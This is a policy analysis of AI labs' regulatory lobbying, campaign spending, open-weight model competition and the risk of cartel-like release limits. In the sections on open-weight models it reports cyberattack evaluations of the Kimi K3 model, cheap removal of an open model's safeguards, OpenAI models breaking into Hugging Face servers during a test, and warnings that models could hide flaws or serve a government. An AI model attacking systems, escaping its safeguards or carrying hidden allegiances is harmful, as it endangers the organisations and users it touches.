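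OpenAI writes in the blueprint that regulation should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Fatima Faisal Khan, the Institute's analyst, calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered", because OpenAI does not specify the threshold or who would pay for compliance. The cost of audits and evaluations could hold back a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Khan also warns that Congress could preempt the state laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them.

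An evaluator that cannot refuse anybody would do little to help a lab seeking barriers to entry. The blueprint looks more like an attempt to get one federal rule, though it would also suit a lab that wanted weak rules if the gap Khan describes opened up.

### Anthropic

Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new AI models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and compared them to cars and aeroplanes. But when California proposed binding rules in SB 1047 the next year, Anthropic asked the legislature to soften them. It offered to support the bill if legislators removed a planned new agency and most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain.

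Amodei explains these mixed feelings in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have forced companies to spend most of their effort on the wrong precautions. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, but could at least rewrite it. His explanation is plausible, but a lab that wanted weak rules would say the same thing. A lab that wanted to keep competitors out would instead have welcomed an agency with powers to intervene early.

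For the next two years Anthropic supported milder laws. Amodei writes that it helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which mainly require large developers to disclose how they handle risks. Anthropic already did much of this, so it gave up little by supporting them, and its support is only weak evidence of sincerity. In June 2025, when RAISE was before the New York legislature, Clark worried publicly that it might burden smaller companies, which a lab hoping for such a burden had no reason to bring up. The bill's sponsors replied that it did not cover those companies.

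That same month Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a proposal in Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. He preferred a federal transparency standard, which could then replace state laws. So Anthropic was also open to preemption, but only in exchange for a federal rule.

In June 2026 Amodei again called for mandatory testing. He wants government to be able to block or withdraw a model that presents unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if their developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. State laws would stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

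The state laws put few duties on a developer that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing, while Anthropic's proposed spending test would cover it in full. A shrewd incumbent would want to slow down such a competitor. But a sincere lab would propose the same test, since a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's sales. Amodei also asks for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would make it harder to use the power to block against a particular competitor.

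Amodei also makes a request in his essay that would hurt competitors more directly. He wants the United States to tighten its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and he names two pending bills that would help. In economic terms this is foreclosure, because it denies Chinese labs an input they need to compete. The reason he gives is military. He fears that a country with powerful AI could overwhelm one that is three years behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, so its support for them doesn't show which reason weighs more.

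In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Hashim argues that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and concludes that business interests seem to have won out over safety. More charitably, Anthropic may have been proposing what it thought Congress would pass. Neither reading supports the regulatory-moat hypothesis, because a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would not propose a weaker bill than the one legislators had already introduced.

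### Google, Meta and a16z

Google never asked for licensing. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should each oversee AI in their own field, with technical guidance from a central agency, and it opposed a "Department of AI". The next year it wrote to Wiener objecting to SB 1047. It signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 but warned that the code and the AI Act could slow European AI. Hassabis's support for a FINRA-style regulator suggests that the head of Google's AI lab may want more oversight than its lobbyists have asked for.

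Meta has opposed binding rules more consistently. It objected to SB 1047, partly because it thought the bill would deter developers from releasing open-weight models, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU code that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta founded with IBM, bought advertisements against RAISE. Meta did call SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

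The venture capital firm a16z is a useful contrast to the labs because it invests in many of the start-ups that a barrier would keep out, although it also owns shares in OpenAI. It campaigned against SB 1047. When SB 53 became law, its head of government affairs said the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but that regulating how companies develop AI risked entrenching the biggest ones.

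In 2025 Google, Meta and a16z all wanted to stop states from regulating AI development. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing the Senate for the ten-year ban on state regulation. Amodei recalled in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted to override all state regulation with no apparent federal approach to replace it. This agreement counts against the regulatory-moat hypothesis, because if state safety laws protected large companies from start-ups, those companies and start-up investors such as a16z should have been on opposite sides.

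### How the positions fit the predictions

The table compares the main positions with the four explanations. "Fits" means an explanation predicts the position, "conflicts" means it predicts the opposite, and "neutral" means it predicts neither.

| Position | Wants barriers | Wants safety | Wants weak rules | Wants one federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks the EU to spare general-purpose models (2022) | Conflicts | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |
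| OpenAI calls for licensing (2023) | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Neutral |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 (2024) | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI proposes a federal blueprint (2026) | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |
| Anthropic calls for tests before release (2023, 2026) | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Neutral |
| Anthropic asks California to soften SB 1047 (2024) | Conflicts | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |
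| Anthropic supports SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 (2025–26) | Neutral | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Anthropic asks for tighter chip export controls (2026) | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
| Anthropic circulates a weak federal bill (2026) | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Neutral |
| Google opposes a single AI agency (2023) | Conflicts | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |
| Google and Meta seek a ban on state AI laws (2025) | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
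| Meta opposes SB 1047 and rejects the EU code (2024–25) | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Neutral |
| a16z opposes SB 1047 and state AI laws (2024–25) | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, OpenAI may have opposed SB 1047 because it sincerely thought a state was the wrong body to regulate frontier AI. But changing a few cells would not change the main pattern. The barrier explanation fits only three of the thirteen rows, and a sincere wish for safety fits those three and one more. No row fits the barrier explanation but conflicts with the safety one. An example would be a lab opposing an exemption for a competitor that posed no danger, or asking for a costly duty that did nothing to reduce risk.

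The federal bills of late 2026 offer a better test. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. None of the three serious frontier bills under consideration by December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A lab that mainly wants preemption should therefore have little enthusiasm for any of the three, while a lab that wants barriers to entry should prefer the MONITOR Act for its approval requirement.

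The labs' requests partly match those of groups that have no models to sell. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further than Congress (ARI 2026). OpenAI's blueprint includes mandatory evaluations but would take away the states' freedom to go further. Anthropic's June proposal is closer to the letter, though it too would let a strong enough federal law displace state laws.

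### What the lobbying money sought

The older technology giants spend the most on federal lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, and Google's parent Alphabet spent $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Much of this money had nothing to do with AI safety. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes and privacy among the largest companies' lobbying subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts 2025 payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work at almost $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

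The specialist AI labs spend less on lobbying but are catching up. Anthropic spent about $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter it spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, a record for each, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which gives higher totals, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

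Lobbying reports name the subjects and bills a company discussed but not which side it took, so they cannot show on their own whether the labs want barriers to entry. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that the labs were also lobbying on antitrust by the autumn.

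### What the campaign money sought

Campaign spending is easier to interpret because it supports or opposes particular candidates. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

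The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

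The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, about 42 percent of their spending on all primaries. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the race did not give voters a choice between regulation and no regulation.

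RAISE puts its main duties on a few very large developers, including OpenAI. If the law protected OpenAI from competition, OpenAI's president was spending his own money against the company's interest. His donations make more sense if he expected such laws to burden OpenAI more than its competitors, or if he wanted to discourage other legislators from writing state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's central demand as a single national framework, which the industry defends by saying that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China.

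The money on Anthropic's side is harder to interpret. Supporting Bores, who wrote a safety law, fits both sincere concern about safety and a wish to burden competitors. But Bores criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October, so the company's money had gone to a cause whose leader wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did.

The spending may not have achieved much. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general-election race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, complained to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He exaggerated, given Public First's $15 million for Bores, but the donors who wanted lighter rules did build the larger network.

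### Capture by weak rules

Research on regulatory capture in AI policy also points more towards weak rules than towards barriers to entry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an interview study by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, defines capture as industry influence that leads to policies harmful to the public. That definition covers both rules that are too strict and rules that are too lax, but the experts interviewed mostly feared lax ones. Thirteen named direct advocacy as a channel of influence, and nine named managing information, which labs can do because they know more about their models than officials do. The study recorded what these experts feared in 2024 and did not measure how often those fears came true.

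AIAL's study, led by Abeba Birhane, looked at the arguments that accompanied corporate influence in 100 news articles. The most frequent, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent and appeals to competitiveness in 12 percent. All eleven recurring arguments that the study identified favour lighter, later or more uniform regulation, and none supports a strict rule that competitors would struggle to meet.

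These percentages are rough. The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection they had assembled on regulation and corporate influence. The innovation argument appeared in 13 percent of the other 75, which all came from Reuters. Two people read each article. At first they named exactly the same methods of influence in only 21 of the 100 articles and had no method in common in 35, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. The Reuters articles run from October 2023 to March 2025, so they miss both Altman's call for licensing and Anthropic's 2026 proposal. A search for requests for barriers would best start with those two periods.

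### How much should a lab's position change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab wants barriers and a 70 percent chance that it is sincere. The lab then supports an exemption for small firms. Suppose also that a lab seeking barriers would do this 30 percent of the time and a sincere lab 70 percent of the time. The new probability that the lab wants barriers is

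(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.09 ÷ 0.58

or about 15 percent. The evidence has halved the suspicion without removing it.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who began at 60 percent would end at 39 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent would end below 5. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades, which is a reason to start low. Large technology firms have more often used existing regulations to their advantage. But few of those firms faced the enormous training costs and fast-following competitors that frontier labs face, so their history is an imperfect guide.

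A lab's support for start-up exemptions is weaker evidence that it doesn't want barriers if it chooses its positions with critics in mind. A lab that wanted barriers would know that opposing exemptions would reveal its motive, so it might support them 60 percent of the time instead of 30. Its support would then lower the probability that it wants barriers only from 30 to about 27 percent. If it supported exemptions as often as a sincere lab would, its support would not be evidence either way. Amodei's reply to the moat charge shows that Anthropic thinks about how its proposals affect competition, but both a sincere lab and a calculating one would do that.

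Counting the same position several times would also be a mistake. A lab that has supported an exemption in California will almost certainly support one in New York, whatever its motives, so Anthropic's support for the second exemption adds little evidence. Treating the two cases as independent would wrongly lower the probability from 30 percent to about 7.

Labs' private statements are more informative because they are not meant for critics. OpenAI's white paper for the EU and Anthropic's draft bill both became public although the labs had not planned it, and both asked for weaker rules than the labs had called for in public. Suppose that a lab seeking barriers would write such a document 20 percent of the time, and other labs 50 percent of the time. Someone who put the chance that a lab seeks barriers at 27 percent, after allowing for critics, would then lower it to about 13 percent. This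 is no reason to think the labs more sincere, though, because a lab that wants weak rules would be expected to ask for them in private.

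## Would limits on open-weight models shut out competitors?

Some limits on open-weight models would shut out competitors, a ban most completely, but others might remove only dangerous models. This matters because, apart from competition among the frontier labs themselves, open-weight models are the main thing that keeps those labs from charging more. If a rule raised only the labs' costs, developers of open-weight models could also take much of the gain.

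### How open-weight models hold down prices

Anthropic decides who may sell access to its Claude models and on what terms, but any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model. A host that charges far more than its computing costs will lose customers to hosts selling the same model, so the price tends towards the cost of running the model.

The price of using an open-weight model limits what a closed lab can charge. Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $1, and a customer thinks a closed model's better work is worth 30 cents more. The closed lab can charge that customer at most $1.30. If a law took the open-weight model away, the customer's next choice would probably be another closed model, whose owner would also want to charge a high price.

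Large companies already use open-weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies were choosing these models for their cost, near-frontier performance and freedom to customise. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

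A company that runs its own downloaded copy of a model is also protected from a supplier that decides to give it worse service. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

But developers can weaken price competition through their licences. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was the strongest open-weight model at the time. Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million a year. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company exceeds it. Reuters reported that Moonshot was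 seeking up to 30 percent of hosts' revenue, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. A host that pays 30 percent must charge at least $1.43 to cover each dollar it spends on computing. On the day the weights were released, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven hosts offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

The licence lets companies run K3 for internal use without paying Moonshot, but only large customers can make use of this. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a company needs at least 20 chips to load the model. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $350,000 a year. A customer who would spend less than that on a hosted version is better off using one.

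### How far behind they are, and how much cheaper

K3 came close to the best closed models. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of nine tests, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for Sol, and Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

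These list prices can exaggerate the saving, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same work. K3 cost an average of 94 cents per task on the index, only about 10 percent less than Sol's $1.04. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which scored about the same as K3, cost $1.80. The much cheaper open-weight models were less capable. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, cost 32 cents per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 4 cents. Moonshot had charged $4 per million output tokens for its previous model, K2.6, and raised its price sharply once it had a model close to the frontier. But it cannot withdraw K2.6, so customers who don't need the improvement can keep using the older model.

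Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

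Raschka's figures do not show a steadily closing gap. On release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Closed labs seem to be the only suppliers at a given level of capability for two to six months, and they keep some customers even after open models catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that developers get open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and attributes the difference to poor tools. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate this weakness.

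### Why safety might justify different treatment

A closed lab can watch how people use its model, block some requests and switch the model off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most capable models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They were offline for nearly three weeks. Moonshot could not have disabled copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

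Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The House committees say this would cost a few thousand dollars of computing for Zhipu's newest model. Attackers might not need to remove K3's safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had turned off those models' safeguards. K3 was therefore less capable, but the public versions of the American models would have been harder to misuse.

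Open-weight models may be further behind in cyberattacks than in general ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in June, and that earlier open models had trailed by six to ten. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. The delay gives defenders some time, but a closed lab's caution protects them only briefly. According to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its own developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but government testers also found Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model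 yet at cyberattacks.

Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its servers during a test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Amodei similarly argues that someone might use a model to make a virus quickly, while vaccinating people takes years. The balance between attack and defense may well differ between cybersecurity and biology, which is a reason to test models for each danger separately.

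Closed models are not secure either. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But Anthropic could at least detect and close the accounts.

### What happened in July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by the 27th. On 20 July, Axios reported that Trump administration officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the ideas as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and warnings about cybersecurity. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said such conduct could lead to sanctions.

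The two leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Sacks said that the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The spokesperson did not explain how the framework would treat open weights. Axios did not report that either lab had asked for a ban.

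On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and other companies published a letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models increase competition and let many people look for flaws. It accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

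Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Amodei wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He admitted that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He also argued that such a restriction would do little for safety, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

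Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of its views. The letter's signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", so OpenAI could sign it and still support many other limits. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still depend on selling closed models. Anthropic's refusal to sign is more informative because the company lost goodwill by refusing. A lab that secretly wanted a ban would have had good reason to sign and avoid suspicion.

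Open-weight models also faced an economic objection that month, separate from safety. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that customers who value frontier models will pay for them, and that if customers switch to something cheaper, that is ordinary competition. But a lab that spends billions on a model and faces a cheap copy three months later may not recover its costs, even if customers value what it invented. Patents exist to deal with this problem. Protecting a lab's investment is a different purpose from preventing cyberattacks, though, and would call for a different rule.

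### Could an open-weight developer comply?

A ban would force American developers to keep their weights private and become closed labs, but Chinese developers could ignore it. Stout explains that putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to it but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu was already on the list when its models were setting records. Stout adds that the president's emergency economic powers do not cover informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC, according to Slashdot, that it is "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models. A ban would be easier to enforce against established businesses, but those businesses are also the customers whose freedom to switch holds prices down.

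Developers could comply with a requirement for testing before release. The British and American institutes published their results on K3 within a week of its announcement and four days before its weights came out. These were preliminary tests, and the overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark. Thorough testing would take longer, and open-weight models would need more of it than closed ones, because the developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model if testers later find they missed something.

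Whether open-weight developers could pass depends on what the testers require. Suppose the rule requires a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks even after users have tried to retrain it. If anyone can remove the refusals for a few thousand dollars, no open-weight model with strong cyber abilities will pass, as Sacks predicted. If testers instead measure what a model can do without its safeguards, weaker models pass and only the most dangerous ones fail. A developer could also try to leave the dangerous abilities out. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising approach.

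Liability for modified copies would be much harder for developers to bear. A developer doesn't know who has downloaded its model or what they have done to it, so it cannot prevent the harm it would have to pay for. Large companies might accept the risk, but an insurer would struggle to set a premium for a start-up. Lawmakers could limit liability to changes that are cheap and foreseeable. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for a copy unless somebody else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it. Removing safeguards costs far less than that, so the developer would still have been responsible for the most likely kind of misuse.

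A Chinese developer cannot comply with a limit based on country of origin, however safe its model is. Such limits have a separate security rationale, because a developer could hide flaws in its model or train it to serve a government's interests. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect either. But country of origin has little to do with misuse, since criminals can use an American open-weight model just as easily.

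If American companies had been forced to give up Chinese models in December, their best open-weight alternative would have been Ergo. By Raschka's measure, switching would have put them about six months behind the frontier instead of about three. The closed labs could then have charged more because their lead over the available open-weight models would have been larger.

So far Washington has mostly avoided bans. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had added no Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation. In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restricted remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). That rule could slow Chinese labs' training whether or not they publish their weights. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing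 US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the administration has also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Customers could still use Chinese models under either measure.

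### A test for foreclosure

A limit on open-weight models is more likely to deny competitors customers or legal permission without a good safety reason if it depends on how a developer releases its model rather than on measured danger. The same is true if the limit doesn't apply to equally capable closed models, or if its sponsors sell the product that customers would have to buy instead.

The table applies these questions to the main proposals.

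| Proposal | Follows measured danger? | Binds closed models of equal capability? | Do sponsors sell closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open-weight models | No, follows form of release | No | No frontier lab openly supports it |
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | No, follows country | Only Chinese ones | No, officials considered it |
| Safety tests for all capable models | Yes | Yes | Yes, Anthropic |
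| Liability for modified copies | Only if limited to serious harm | In theory, but outsiders can rarely modify them | Depends on the bill |
| Action against distillation | No, follows training method | Yes | Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | No, follows country | Only Chinese ones | No, officials are considering it |

A general ban is the worst option because it would remove harmless models along with dangerous ones and leave equally capable closed models on sale. Safety tests are the best, even though a company that sells closed models is asking for them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a similar view of Anthropic's position. It finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks regulation should focus on capability and risk, because restricting access may favour large AI companies.

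Open-weight models may fail a safety test more often than closed ones even if the rule applies to both. An open-weight model may be more dangerous than an equally capable closed one because nobody can monitor it. If that is why open-weight models fail more often, the rule is still based on measured danger. It would be a warning sign if the test failed open-weight models that could do nothing harmful, or excused a closed model whose safeguards were just as easy to defeat.

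An American testing law might also protect the closed labs less than critics expect. Amodei says that testing would need to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part. If China did not, the law would apply to Amazon's Ergo, but anyone could still download China's Kimi. To keep out the strongest open-weight competitors, Congress would have to stop American companies from hosting or using untested foreign models. A lab's position on that provision would be better evidence of its motives than its support for testing is.

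Action against distillation is a harder case. A developer can comply by training its models some other way, and a lab has a fair complaint if a competitor uses fake accounts to copy its work. But Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the frontier, so stopping it would lengthen the time Anthropic has no open-weight competitor at its level. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict models whose developers had copied nobody. A narrow rule against fraudulent accounts would avoid most of this problem. Stout would rather leave the matter to the labs, which can detect suspicious accounts sooner than any regulator. He thinks restricting open models would reward the labs for poor security.

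The defenders of open weights also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to everybody who hosts a model, so it gains from having many hosts. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that open-weight models run on. Meta has long given models away, which makes it harder for competitors to charge for theirs. Economists call this commoditising a complement. When one product becomes cheap, people buy more of whatever goes with it. DoorDash, which signed the letter, was among the companies the House committees investigated for using Chinese models. The signatories also ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and several of them sell computing.

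Given these interests, many who signed the letter would have opposed a ban even if they had thought open weights were dangerous, so its 235 signatures are weaker evidence than they seem.

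## How could joint limits on capability or release work as a cartel?

AI labs compete mainly by releasing better models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly can hurt customers just as an agreement to raise prices would. Suppose that in January a business could switch to a model worth $30 a month more to it than its current one, at the same price. If the labs agree to hold the better model back until July, the business loses $180 of value, the same as if they had raised its bill by $30 a month for six months.

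Labs that jointly limited capability or release might sell as much as before at the same prices, so an official who looked only at prices and sales could miss the harm. Abbott's *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026) lists suppression of innovation, along with output restriction, price coordination and exclusion, as ways competitors can harm consumers by working together. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that AI labs could collude on release dates, performance metrics and evaluations as well as on price, though they knew of no examples.

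### What the labs could save

In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies are stuck in a race that only an agreement not to compete could end. Customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a lab that has just paid for one model must immediately start on a better one. Makers of AI gadgets at a trade fair told Doctorow that they could switch suppliers with a click if theirs raised its prices.

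Suppose a lab spends $3 billion developing a model that stays competitive for six months. To break even, it must earn $500 million a month from the model after running costs. If all the labs wait three months longer before releasing anything better, the lab needs only $333 million a month. It also avoids having to cut its price to compete with a better model.

How much the labs gain depends on what they agree to restrict. Delaying releases protects sales of old models, but the labs still pay for research. Limiting training can also save research money, though less for labs that have already bought the chips. Those labs might use the chips to serve more customers, pushing prices down. Labs with similar models might also compete harder on price once they stopped competing on quality. A pact on training alone could therefore earn its members less than they hoped, unless their products differed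 enough or they also had an understanding about prices.

Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, reports journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols's suggestion that a slowdown could save OpenAI money on research and stop weaker American competitors from catching up. The saving is plausible, but a slowdown that binds only the leaders would help weaker competitors catch up. To hold them back, the leaders would have to apply the slowdown to them too or raise their costs. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could do this. It also suggests that a pause could be a convenient excuse if models were going to stop improving anyway. There was little sign in 2026 that they were. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling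 roughly every four months.

### When a promise to hold back is stable

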